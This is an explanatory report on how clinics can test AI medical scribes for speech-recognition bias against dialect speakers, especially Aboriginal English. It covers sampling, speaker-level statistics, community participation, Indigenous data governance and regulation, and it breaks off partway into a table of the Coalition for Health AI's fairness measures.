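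Ten men, two from each of five British varieties, performed the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions. Google's software had a word error rate of 15% for one speaker of Multicultural London English and 31% for the other, who used many more accent features. The two speakers of urban West Yorkshire English had the lowest rates, 9% and 10%. Their accents were strong, but they spoke slowly. The two speakers of Received Pronunciation, a prestigious accent, had rates of 16% and 18%. With only one speaker per variety, a tester could have reached very different conclusions about accents depending on which men were chosen.

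A test needs speakers with both mild and strong forms of a dialect, and recruiters will probably have to seek out those with strong forms. People who answer a hospital's advertisement for volunteers are likely to be those most at ease with hospitals and the English used there.

Error rates also differ by gender. Koenecke and colleagues found an average WER of 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, compared with 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The Black men also used more dialect features, so a dialect group made up mostly of women would make the software look more accurate than it is.

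A test can easily miss older people, who see doctors most. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Fair-Speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States that Meta built to compare speech recognition across groups. Meta left out people aged 66 and over because too few had taken part.

The test should also include people whose illness affects their speech, such as those who are breathless or whose speech is slurred after a stroke. Illness can affect recognition more than region does, as Zhang and colleagues found for severe dysarthria.

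Two dialect groups, three age bands, two genders and the presence or absence of a speech-affecting illness make 24 combinations. Twenty people in each would mean 480 recordings, more than a clinic can realistically collect. It is more practical to give the dialect group and the mainstream group the same mix of ages, genders and illnesses, so that a difference in their results isn't caused by a difference in age. Then only the comparison between dialects needs the full number of people.

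### Read, acted, synthetic and real speech

Reading aloud is the cheapest way to collect speech, but it can misrepresent how many errors a system makes when people talk normally, and by different amounts for different groups. Patel and colleagues tested their systems on Dutch speakers who read aloud and talked to a machine. With the most accurate system, the WER for native teenagers was 18% when they read and 26% when they talked. For native speakers over 65 it was 26% and 37%. For non-native adults it fell from 58% when they read to 54% when they talked, perhaps because reading a second language aloud is hard. Because the difference varies between groups, a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the results of a reading test.

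Metzger and colleagues report that some recent systems still had a gap of about 10 points on scripted English and about 20 on unscripted English. The larger figure has weak support. The unscripted recordings come from 22 second-language speakers describing a picture story and total 26 minutes, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). The collection had no unscripted speech from native speakers, so one of the researchers recorded the mainstream sample.

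Researchers sometimes use read speech for convenience even when they have recorded conversation. The archive behind *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* holds about nine hours of conversation suitable for the same analysis. The team used only the word lists because the conversations lacked detailed phonetic labels, but it expects conversation to contain more dialect features.

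Volunteers speak more naturally when they answer open questions than when they read from a script. Veliche and colleagues asked people how they would search for a song or make plans with friends, because people reading aloud pause in unnatural places and stumble over unfamiliar names. A clinic could ask volunteers to describe the last time they felt ill.

Acted consultations add a second speaker and let the tester plant a drug, a dose or a denial in every conversation, so the tester knows the right answer in advance. The actors should be speakers of the dialect and work from a card with the facts of the illness instead of a script, so that they use their own grammar.

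Synthetic voices can't replace people in the test. A thousand sentences in one synthetic voice still represent only one speaker, and a developer's choice of voices doesn't show how much real speakers vary. Synthetic voices are useful for repeat testing, since a clinic can play an identical test to the scribe after every software update.

Real consultations are the best evidence, but the choice of recordings can bias the test. Zolnoori and colleagues chose long, quiet visits with talkative patients, which left out patients who say little and homes with the television on. A clinic should test on consultations as they come, with the patients' consent, and keep the scribe's drafts out of the medical record.

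| Recording | What it is good for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentences | The same words from everyone, cheaply | Dialect grammar and vocabulary, hesitation |
| Acted consultations | Planted drugs, doses and denials | Pain, worry and ordinary interruptions |
| Synthetic voices | Repeating an identical test after an update | How much real people differ |
| Real consultations | The speech the scribe will have to transcribe | Rare errors, if the sample is small; patients who decline |

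A reasonable plan is to use acted consultations for most of the test and a smaller set of real ones to check whether the acted ones were too easy.

### Speaking for the microphone

People change how they speak when a stranger is recording them. Linguists call this the observer's paradox, since they want to hear how people talk when nobody is observing them. In a dialect test, this change makes the error rate look lower than it is.

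Voice technology also prompts the same shift. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, 28 of 30 African American participants reported changing their dialect so that voice technology would recognize their speech. One said he would "talk real clear" and avoid his usual slang. People who have learned to do this at home will probably also do it when a researcher says the recording is a test of speech recognition.

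Recording volunteers alone with a phone may also distort the results. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* compared how people talked to a smart speaker and to a person, and found that their utterances to the device were longer and higher-pitched. Most earlier studies also found that people spoke more slowly to devices. In Hung and colleagues' test, the slowest speakers had the lowest error rates, so volunteers who slow down for the phone may get better transcripts than they would in a consultation. Volunteers should therefore have someone with them to talk to while they record.

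People speak differently depending on who they are talking to. *Perception in Black and White* uses recordings of six young men who had grown up speaking both African American and mainstream English. Each played an icebreaker game with two close friends, one Black and one white, without being told which variety to use. A clinic could adapt this by asking volunteers to tell the same story about their health twice, once to a relative or friend and once to a clinician they have just met. With Aboriginal speakers, both conversations could take the form of yarning.

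Patients shift toward the standard dialect in real consultations, some of them a great deal, so a test made only of chat between friends could exaggerate the errors. Scoring both kinds of speech gives a range. If the word error rate is 14% when people talk to the clinician and 31% when they talk to a cousin, the clinic can expect about 14% on an ordinary day, but the rate could be closer to 31% when a patient is too ill to keep up the effort.

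### The speaker is the unit

Wormald and Harrington recorded about five minutes of talk from each of 13 young British men, in a quiet room with microphones worn at the neck. The WER was between 6% and 8.5% for nine of the men. It was 3% for one man and 32% for another, who spoke fast, ran his sounds together and often broke off mid-word. Another hour of that man's speech would reveal almost nothing about men like the other twelve.

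Utterances by the same person resemble one another, so each new one adds less information than an utterance by somebody new. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intra-speaker correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if two utterances by one person are no more alike than utterances by two different people, and 1 if every utterance by a person gives the same result. The design effect is the factor by which this shrinks the sample:

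design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of utterances per speaker. With 20 speakers, 50 utterances each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 1,000 utterances carry about as much information as 93 independent ones (1,000 / 10.8).

Recording the same 20 people for longer barely helps, because their utterances can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent ones (20 / 0.2), however many they record. Forty speakers with 25 utterances each also produce 1,000 in total, but the design effect falls to 5.8, so the recordings are equivalent to about 172 independent utterances.

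The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. Hung and colleagues' figures imply a correlation nearer 0.4, but those figures are for whole answers to a question. Short utterances vary more from one to the next, so their correlation should be lower.

In the New York study, Zolnoori and colleagues had 860 utterances from ten patients, or 86 each, and their significance tests appear to have treated every utterance as independent. If the correlation between utterances from the same patient is 0.2, the design effect is 18 and the 860 utterances carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 17-point gaps may well be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than the p-values indicate. The 2020 gap is still well supported after the same correction, because it was 16 points across 115 speakers.

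### How many speakers?

The number of speakers needed depends on how much people within a group differ from one another and on how small a gap the clinic wants to be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

n per group = 15.7 × SD² / gap²

SD is the standard deviation of the speakers' error rates, which measures how far the rates typically lie from the group's average. The 15.7 comes from two conventions, that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists and that it should have only a 5% chance of finding one if it doesn't.

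With a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes 15.7 × 144 / 25, or 91 speakers per group. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 23 per group. Halving the gap quadruples the number of speakers needed.

There appears to be no published SD for patients who speak a minority dialect, so 12 points is also an assumption. Hung and colleagues' ten error rates have an SD of about 7 points. Wormald and Harrington's results give an SD of about 7 or 8, but roughly half that without the man at 32%. Both studies used good recordings of men only, so error rates should vary more in a real clinic. The earlier example of Aboriginal English has an SD of 12 with nine light speakers at 10% and one heavy speaker at 50%, and an SD of 20 with five of each.

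| SD between speakers | Speakers per group to detect a 5-point gap | Speakers per group to detect a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 31 | 8 |
| 12 points | 91 | 23 |
| 20 points | 252 | 63 |

The smallest of these numbers are slightly too low, so a tester should add one or two speakers per group. If the two groups have different SDs, the tester can replace SD² with the average of their squared SDs.

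A clinic could start with a dozen speakers per group, measure the SD and recalculate the number of speakers it needs. But if a dozen people give an SD of 12 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 8.5 to 20, so the clinic should plan for the upper part of that range.

Comparing the share of notes with a critical error takes more people. In the earlier example, 38% of notes for dialect speakers and 24% for mainstream speakers contained one. Detecting that difference takes about 168 patients per group, with one consultation each.

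### Resampling people, and modelling them

Once the recordings exist, the tester needs a 95% confidence interval for the gap, which is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true gap in 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. The simplest way to get one is to bootstrap by speaker. A program draws speakers at random from the dialect group, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the group contains, and uses everything each of them said. It does the same for the mainstream group, calculates the gap, and repeats the process at least a thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of those gaps.

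Many tests resample utterances instead of speakers, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow. In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) simulated 3,000 utterances with a known difference between two systems. The utterances were in blocks of 30, as if 100 people had spoken 30 each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each block. Resampling utterances gave "95%" intervals that contained the true difference only 54.4% of the time, compared with 94.7% for resampling whole blocks. The block intervals were about 2.6 times as wide, which is the square root of the design effect, 6.8.

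Grouping test recordings by speaker isn't always enough. Patients of the same doctor share a room, a phone and a style of questioning, so recognition errors on their speech may be correlated. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (Liu and Peng, 2022) offers a statistical method for finding such clusters when they aren't obvious. A clinic can get most of the benefit by using several rooms and doctors, and including both dialect and mainstream speakers for each.

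A mixed-effects model does the same job and can also allow for other differences between the groups. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, write it roughly like this:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group + speaker + other factors

The "speaker" term accounts for some people being easier or harder to transcribe than their group's average, and the model estimates how much people vary. The "other factors" might be age or background noise.

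Their example from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, shows what goes wrong without the speaker term. In a simple comparison, WER was significantly lower for men than for women on the easier recordings, from 40 readers, but significantly higher for men on the harder ones, from 33 readers. With the speaker term, neither difference was significant. The readers happened to include a few people who were easy or hard to transcribe.

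They also simulated two groups with identical underlying accuracy, in which a nuisance factor raised errors in 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. The simple comparison found a difference between the groups 83% of the time. A model that included the factor found one 5% of the time, which is the expected false-positive rate.

A comparison between groups can adjust for too much. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) adds a term for the content of each utterance, which makes sense when groups happen to talk about different things. But if dialect speakers use words that the software doesn't know, adjusting for those words may remove part of the gap in accuracy that patients will experience. The report to the clinic should give the unadjusted gap as well.

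### "No significant difference" is not equality

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no gap, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Fair-Speech had only 17 speakers in its Middle Eastern or North African group, and their error rate did not differ significantly from that of the white speakers. The confidence interval, however, ran from about 20% lower to about 64% higher. This result therefore doesn't show that the software works equally well for both groups, and the same caution applies to the Bristol team's null result for accents.

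To support a claim of equal performance, the tester has to choose an equivalence margin before seeing any results. This is the largest performance gap the clinic would accept as unimportant. The clinic can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and one scribe has a gap of 2 points, with an interval from −6 to 10. The gap isn't significant, but the scribe fails because the true gap could be 10. Another scribe has a gap of 3 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5. This gap is significant, but the scribe passes because even the worst plausible value is under 5. A clinic that looked only at significance would have preferred the first scribe.

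A clinic concerned only about worse results for dialect speakers can check just the upper end of the interval. With an SD of 12 points and a margin of 5, it needs about 91 speakers per group if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 2 points, only 3 points of the margin remain, and it needs 252. The expense of passing such a test may be why vendors rarely offer one.

Setting the margin requires a judgment about patients that can't be derived from statistics. Word error rate (WER) weights all errors equally, so critical errors need a separate, tighter margin.

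### Errors that never turned up

Some critical errors are so rare that a test may contain none. By the rule of three, if a scribe makes no error of a certain kind in n consultations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, a scribe that records no false allergies in 300 consultations could still record them in 1% of consultations, or 300 a year at a clinic that holds 30,000 consultations annually.

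The rule is based on the highest error rate at which a test with no errors would still be plausible. If 1% of consultations contain an error, the chance of 300 in a row without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 3,000 consultations without an error.

The calculation applies to each group separately. If only 30 of the 300 consultations were with dialect speakers, the limit for them is about 10%, however good the overall result is. The calculation also assumes that the consultations are independent. Three hundred recordings of the same 20 people count as far fewer than 300 independent consultations, for the same reason that 1,000 utterances counted as only 93.

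A clinic can't collect 3,000 recordings for every kind of error, but it can use acted consultations to make rare situations common in the test. Each one might include an allergy, a stopped medicine and a symptom on one side of the body. The clinic can then measure how often the scribe gets an allergy wrong when someone mentions one, using far fewer recordings than if it waited for allergies to come up.

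### Reporting the worst-served group

The results should show every group's own error rate, its interval and its number of speakers, with the worst-served group at the top.

The gap in errors between groups is not enough on its own to judge a system, as Whisper's poor transcripts for both groups in New York showed. On read speech in Patel and colleagues' comparison of five systems, untuned Whisper had the highest average error but the smallest gaps on three of four measures of bias.

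Ranking groups by average word error rate (WER) may not show which group a system serves worst. On Fair-Speech, one of Meta's own models had a WER of 5.1% for Hispanic speakers and 4.9% for Black speakers, which puts Hispanic speakers last. But the mixed-effects analysis of the same model estimated the rate for Hispanic speakers at about half the rate for Black speakers. This is probably because a few people with very high error rates can pull up a simple average, while the mixed-effects analysis describes a more typical speaker. A hospital needs to know about both the typical speaker and the people with very high error rates, so it should look at each speaker's results as well as the group figures.

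Small groups also tend to rank best or worst by chance. If a test compares 15 groups of six people, the group with the worst result will probably look worse than it really is. Recording new speakers from that group and testing again is better than dismissing the result or publishing it as the size of the gap.

### When the community is small

Some clinics serve only 40 speakers of a dialect, or only six, so they can't recruit 91. They still have several ways to learn more from the speakers they serve.

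Recording most of a small community gives a more precise estimate than the formula suggests, because the formula is meant for an unlimited population and the clinic wants to know about these patients. If 30 of 40 speakers take part, the uncertainty about the group's average is about half what it would be for 30 people from a large city. This added precision applies only to current patients, so the system could still perform much worse for a newcomer with a heavier form of the dialect.

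Mainstream speakers are easier to find, and adding more of them helps up to a point. A test with 20 dialect speakers and 100 mainstream speakers compares the two groups about as precisely as a test with 33 of each. With only 20 dialect speakers, adding more mainstream speakers can never make the comparison more precise than it would be with 40 of each.

A clinic choosing between two scribes can test both on the same recordings, so that differences between speakers largely cancel out. This shows which scribe is better for the dialect speakers, but not whether either is good enough. Neighbouring clinics can also pool their recordings if their patients speak alike. Speakers of the dialect can judge that better than someone looking at a map.

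A small sample can reveal a huge gap but can't rule out a moderate one. If all six dialect speakers have higher error rates than all six mainstream speakers, chance alone would produce that result once in 924 tests. But if error rates within each group have a standard deviation of 12 points, six speakers per group give a good chance of detecting only gaps of about 19 points or more. If no gap appears, the clinic should record that it tested the scribe with six speakers per group and could not rule out a serious difference.

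With so few people, individual cases are more useful than averages. The clinic can review each person's critical errors to see what the software misheard. It should avoid publishing results by age or gender, since in a community of 40 a line about "one woman over 70" may identify her.

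## Who should take part in designing the test?

A statistician can work out how many people a clinic should record, but not what a patient meant by a word or which errors patients would tolerate. Those questions require judgment and knowledge from different people.

| Decision | Who has the knowledge | What a doctor working alone could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which situations to record | Patients, Aboriginal health workers, interpreters | Relatives who answer for the patient; subjects people avoid in front of a microphone |
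| What counts as correct | Dialect speakers, linguists, the person recorded | What a word, a "yeah" or a silence meant |
| Which errors are serious | Clinicians, dialect speakers, patients | Changes of meaning in the dialect; harm outside medicine |
| What result is good enough | Patients and clinicians, with a statistician to explain the options | How the risk looks to the people who bear it |
| Who keeps the recordings | The people recorded and their community organisations | Later uses that nobody agreed to |

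### Situations and transcripts

Aboriginal health workers provide care and often help patients and doctors understand each other. They may know that an aunt usually answers for her nephew, or that some patients say yes to end an uncomfortable conversation. A Kriol-English interpreter can judge when a patient's speech is so close to Kriol that the patient needs an interpreter more than a better scribe. A tester could turn any of these situations into a test scenario.

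Patients know which subjects they would avoid discussing in front of a microphone. YouGov polled 4,039 adults in April for Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). It found that 48% would be comfortable with an AI scribe at a routine health check, but only 29% would be when discussing sexual health, 28% mental health and 23% domestic abuse. Few patients are likely to let a tester record those conversations, so the test needs acted versions.

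Dialect speakers and linguists can agree on what somebody said, but only the speaker knows what they meant. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI-written notes in their NHS app did not match what they had intended to say. The transcript behind those notes may still have been accurate word for word. A tester can ask each volunteer to check the reference transcript and the draft note soon after the recording, while they remember the conversation.

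The vendor should help set up the test, because it can tell the tester which audio formats the scribe accepts, which version is running and whether the clinic can load a list of local words. But it should not help choose the recordings, because a vendor who sees them beforehand could adjust the product to them.

### Errors that patients caught

Healthwatch began its research after patients told its local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. Besides the poll, it collected 44 stories through a short survey open to anyone. Several came from patients who had noticed errors that health professionals had missed. In one case, an AI-written summary contained a wrong diagnosis. The patient pointed it out, and the service eventually corrected it but called it a typo.

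These stories do not show how often this happens, because Healthwatch gives no exact count and people who have had a bad experience are more likely to answer such a survey. Healthwatch also says it is unclear whether scribes cause more errors than clinicians who write their own notes, and one patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Some people worried that a scribe would misunderstand regional accents, but Healthwatch did not compare errors by accent.

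The patient who caught the wrong diagnosis was also a health professional. Other patients may not recognise a medical error, or may not know that software drafted the note. In the poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of any scribe, though many of their appointments may not have involved one. A clinic therefore can't count on patients to catch errors after the launch.

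Before the system is used in care, the test team can ask volunteers who speak the dialect to mark anything wrong in the draft notes, and then have clinicians rate how serious each error is. Patients may also see harms that a clinical rating leaves out. For example, an invented line about heavy drinking may not affect the treatment of a sprained wrist, but a parent may fear what a child protection worker would make of it.

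### The work of being misheard

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Siyu Liang and Alicia Beckford Wassink of the University of Washington asked people what happens when voice technology fails to understand them. Between July 2023 and August 2025 their team recruited 494 people at four American sites. They analysed answers from the 215 who had the right background and nearly completed the questionnaire: 86 in Atlanta, 61 on the Gulf Coast, 43 in Miami Beach and 25 in Tucson. Most of the Atlanta group were Black and most of the Tucson group were Native American. The other two groups included French Creole speakers and people of Caribbean heritage. Participants spoke to an interviewer or answered online.

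Asked which problems on a list they had experienced, 53.5% of respondents chose cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. When the software failed, 82.8% repeated themselves. Another 73% spoke louder and 71% slowed down at the three sites where the questionnaire offered those options.

Word error rate (WER) does not capture the effort people make to be understood. If a woman has to say a sentence three times before the software gets it right, a tester who scores only the last attempt will record a WER of 0%. WER also doesn't measure how the experience affects her. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Many participants understood that developers had not built the technology with them in mind, yet some blamed themselves when it failed.

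Liang and Wassink did not measure error rates, so their study can't show how many errors it takes to cause such feelings. The volunteers were also mostly young, with average ages between 23 and 34 at the four sites. Half said they stop using the technology when it fails, which Liang and Wassink interpret as giving it up completely. But everyone in the study reported using voice technology regularly, so many may have meant that they stop only for the moment.

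Unlike a phone assistant, a scribe usually gives the patient no sign that it has misheard, so the patient has no reason to repeat anything. Instead, the patient may have to get the note corrected after reading it. After each recording, a tester could ask volunteers whether they changed how they spoke, and whether they would feel able to ask the clinic to correct the note. If many volunteers had put on the "white voice" that some Aboriginal interviewees described in 2025, a low WER would be weak evidence that the scribe handles their usual speech well.

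### Who sets the pass mark

Doctors gain much of the time a scribe saves, while patients bear most of the harm from a wrong note. That is a good reason for doctors not to set the test's pass mark alone, and the vendor should not set it at all.

Patients can say whether they would accept the scribe if, for people who speak as they do, one more note in every 50 had a wrong medicine in it, but they can't do much with a question about a 5-point equivalence margin. Some may accept a small risk in return for a doctor who looks at them instead of a screen. Others may accept it only on certain conditions. In the Healthwatch poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the health professional clearly committed to checking what the scribe wrote.

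A clinic needs a group with the authority to make a decision based on these answers. An Aboriginal community-controlled health service already has one in its board, which local Aboriginal people elect. Other clinics could give patients voting seats on the group that approves the scribe.

### The Google and University of Western Australia project

The best-documented example of shared design is the project to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English. The team is collecting recordings for development, not for a clinical test, but it has had to make many of the same decisions.

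Before the project had funding, the researchers invited Aboriginal scholars to join an advisory committee. Hutchinson and colleagues name two members: Clint Bracknell, a Nyungar professor of music, and Sharon Davis, an education leader from the Bardi and Kija peoples. The committee meets online every three months. At its first meeting it discussed culturally safe ways to collect recordings, and later how to share them and ensure that most of the research assistants were Indigenous.

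Glenys Collard, a Nyungar scholar and first-language speaker of Aboriginal English, directs the project with the linguist Celeste Rodríguez Louro. All the fieldworkers are First Nations people. Indigenous team members also help design the prompts and transcription rules, and check the finished material. The project pays speakers and lets them record at home, where they are likely to be more comfortable than in an office.

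Which prompts are suitable depends on who will hear the recordings. In an earlier project, Collard and Rodríguez Louro used unstructured yarning, and people told stories about dispossession, trauma and suicide. Those recordings are closed to outsiders. Because Google would use the new recordings, the two researchers recommended pictures that would steer people towards safer subjects. Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned company, designed the pictures around everyday themes. Collard and the Aboriginal research assistants also screen the audio and transcripts before sharing them, and erase anything culturally unsafe, such as stories of trauma or loss.

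A clinic can't copy these prompts, because they avoid subjects that often come up in medical consultations. Even asking volunteers about the last time they felt ill may bring up a death in the family, so it is safer to give them a card describing an invented illness. A clinic that keeps its recordings private can also allow more natural conversation than a project that plans to share them. But the scribe often processes audio on the vendor's servers, so the clinic can promise privacy only if the vendor agrees not to keep or reuse the recordings.

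The university owns the recordings, and Google owns any speech recognition models it develops with them. According to Hutchinson, Google also gets a licence to use the data commercially. People who contribute their voices therefore have some protection against misuse of the recordings, but they do not own the product.

The university's researchers also negotiated a clause on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, which covers heritage such as stories, languages and traditional knowledge. Google and the university signed the agreement in November 2023. In the clause, they acknowledge that Australian protocols, such as the Australia Council for the Arts' protocols for using First Nations cultural property, "may be relevant". They also commit to work together during the research term to agree how far those protocols should apply.

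The clause is mainly a promise to negotiate. It does not make any particular protocol binding or provide for what happens if the parties disagree, and the duty to negotiate lasts only for the research term, although the recordings may exist for much longer. Other parts of the agreement may be firmer. A clinic drafting its own agreement could name the protocol that applies and the person who can order a recording deleted.

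Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the partnership had limits. The project did not come from the community, and Indigenous people did not have full control over its purpose because Google set the technological goal. Collard and a Google employee are among the four authors, which makes the admission more credible.

The committee's power is less clear. In the University of Western Australia's *First Nations people to benefit from inclusive technology partnership* (2025), its role is to "oversee the project", while Hutchinson and colleagues describe it as providing critical feedback. Neither account gives it a veto. The university also lists both named advisers as members of the Language Lab, which runs the project. That does not make their advice less sound, but a clinic would do well to have at least one adviser with no tie to the people running the test.

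### Indigenous data governance

Brennan (2026), in *Governance key to realising Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, reports that Australia's national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies defines Indigenous data sovereignty as the right of First Nations peoples to control how others collect, access, own and use data about their communities, cultures, lands and resources. Indigenous data governance consists of the people and rules through which they exercise that control.

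The *Framework for the Governance of Indigenous Data* (2026), written for Australian research in the humanities and social sciences, draws on two sets of principles. Under FAIR, researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The two can conflict. For example, other clinics would benefit if a clinic shared its recordings of Aboriginal patients, but the patients' community may not want that. The framework allows openness only where it does not compromise Indigenous rights or cultural protocols.

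The framework defines Indigenous data to include information about Indigenous people as well as information they produce. By that definition, the test's error rates are Indigenous data, and the community should have a say in how the clinic publishes them. A headline about a 40% error rate "for Aboriginal patients" could easily make the patients' speech sound like the problem.

The federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has made a similar commitment for its own data. In its *Governance of Indigenous Data Implementation Plan* (2026), it undertakes to work with First Nations people so that they can exercise ownership and control at every stage. The plan responds to a government-wide framework that guides the public service, described in the OECD's *Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data* (2026). For a private GP clinic, adopting such principles would probably be voluntary.

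Aboriginal health organisations have raised more practical questions. Goodman, Shinners and Mahoney (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for healthcare in Australian Indigenous communities*, describe four workshops with 53 people, including executives, clinicians and IT staff. Participants asked who would own a dataset, who would update it and who would correct wrong information once an AI system had used it. They wanted clear responsibility for fixing errors and a record of each version. A test needs the same arrangements, so that if a speaker finds a mistake in a reference transcript, someone has the authority to correct it and recalculate the scores.

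### Objections, and evidence that participation matters

One objection is that participation is often for show. A committee that meets after the important decisions can make someone else's plan look shared, which critics call "participation-washing". This criticism only partly applies to the Google project, because Aboriginal advice changed how the team collected speech, but not the project's goal. Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) calls for Indigenous people to have formal decision-making roles in governing AI. A clinic could do this by giving a panel the power to add test scenarios and refuse to release recordings. The clinic could also publish each of the panel's recommendations and how it responded to them.

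Nobody appears to have run the same test with and without participation, so it is harder to show that participation makes a test more accurate. There is indirect evidence from Heuser and colleagues, who found that a system's word error rate depends partly on who wrote the reference transcript. Liang and Wassink revised their questionnaire after comments from a Black community advisory board in Seattle, but do not report what changed.

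A clinic could measure how much a dialect speaker adds by having two clinicians rate the severity of 100 recognition errors from dialect recordings, then rate them again after a dialect speaker has explained what each patient meant. If the number of errors rated critical rose from 12 to 19, the clinicians alone would have missed more than a third of the critical errors.

Taking part is also work, and small communities receive many such requests. When Liang and Wassink asked people whether they would provide voice samples to improve the technology, 75.5% said yes and 17.9% said maybe. These people had already volunteered for a study, so the figures probably overstate the wider community's willingness. At least one person who offered to help also wanted to be paid, saying, "I feel I should be compensated."

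Clinics should pay the community members who help design the test and ask less of them. Goodman and colleagues paid community-controlled organisations, where appropriate, to coordinate workshops. Six advisers who each attend four two-hour meetings give 48 hours in total. At a hypothetical rate of A$100 an hour, that costs A$4,800, which a clinic can budget for from the start. National testing would spare communities from answering the same questions for every clinic. Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record* recommends that Australia's AI Safety Institute test AI scribes for bias across accents and languages and publish the results.

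Another objection is that nobody can speak for a whole dialect. Hutchinson and colleagues accept this. Besides Collard, they hired three research assistants, all Nyungar, from the south-west of Western Australia, while the project also covers the Pilbara, Queensland and Alice Springs. Organisations can't represent everyone either. Goodman and colleagues ran Aboriginal-led workshops, but patients and the broader community were outside the workshops' scope.

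A clinic needs several people who know how its own patients talk, not a single representative of the dialect. They should include older people and speakers of the heavier forms. They will sometimes disagree, as clinicians do when they rate errors, and the tester can record both answers.

Participation also takes time. Dudley-Nicholson reported two possible causes of delay to Google's launch, cultural sensitivities and a lack of reference materials, so it is unclear how much of any delay is due to consultation. A clinic's test would also be much smaller than the project, which covers several regions. But a clinic that consulted its advisers only every three months, as the project does, could easily wait half a year for answers to two successive questions.

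One participant in Goodman and colleagues' workshops pointed out that if Aboriginal organisations waited for good policies and cultural protocols, others might start using AI "for" or "about" them in the meantime, and asked, "How long do we wait?" The harm from waiting depends on whether the clinic's doctors already use a scribe. If they still type their own notes, a month of consultation means they lose the time a scribe might save them that month. If they already use a scribe, untested drafts keep entering patients' records while the panel meets, so the clinic has reason to pause the scribe or to start with a one-day session on the most dangerous errors.

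## What should a health service require before switching a tool on?

Regulators in Australia, the UK and the United States do not appear to require vendors to show how well a scribe works for speakers of a minority dialect. A health service that wants this evidence has to ask the vendor for it, run its own tests, and write into the contract what happens if the results are bad.

### What the rules ask about accents and dialects

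GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* explains that Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), does not class an AI scribe as a medical device if it only turns a consultation into a written record. A scribe that interprets the conversation, for example by suggesting a diagnosis the doctor did not state, is a medical device, and the supplier must register it before selling it. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that the TGA examined 12 scribes and found device functions in eight, none of which the suppliers had registered. The TGA has since moved from talking to vendors to enforcement, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety* (2026).

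This work does not cover accuracy for particular speakers. The TGA told the campaign group Digital Rights Watch in writing that its review would not assess how vendors had trained or validated their models.

Two other Australian bodies come closer to answering the question, but neither sets a test or an error rate. Ahpra, which regulates health practitioners, asks them to understand the bias that AI's data and algorithms can contain, particularly as it affects Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients. The privacy regulator warns that a system trained on overseas data may not meet the Privacy Act's accuracy requirement in an Australian clinic.

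The UK loosened its rules in July 2026. Previously, suppliers had to register a scribe as a low-risk medical device to join the NHS list of suppliers. Under *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), a scribe is no longer classed as a device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. The same scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that regulators may therefore treat similar products differently, and that more of the responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and hospitals.

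The MHRA's guidance does not mention accents, dialects or results by group. Neither does NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the letter the two bodies sent to NHS leaders on the same day.

The only direct instruction is in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which tells organisations to check that a scribe copes with the range of accents among its users and their patients, and to watch for groups of patients who stay away from the service because of the scribe. It also suggests asking suppliers whether the software can handle variations in dialect and whether it strips out extended silences, which matters for Aboriginal English as well. But it does not say how many speakers to test or what result counts as working well. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's list, and NHS England checks only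 that their paperwork is complete.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software that diagnoses or recommends treatment. A 2016 law excluded administrative software, and vendors have generally sold note-drafting scribes without the agency's review. A 2024 civil rights rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required health organisations that take federal money to look for decision support tools that use factors such as race or national origin, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty may well not apply to scribes, which draft notes and do not normally take a patient's race as an input. The provision also does not require testing by dialect. Federal rules like these can change with the administration, so a hospital should check the current text.

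### The Coalition for Health AI's thresholds

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, lists three numerical measures of fairness in speech recognition in its voluntary *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for scribes. All three compare groups by characteristics such as dialect, accent or race.

| CHAI measure | Suggested limit | Response to a breach |
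|---|---|---|
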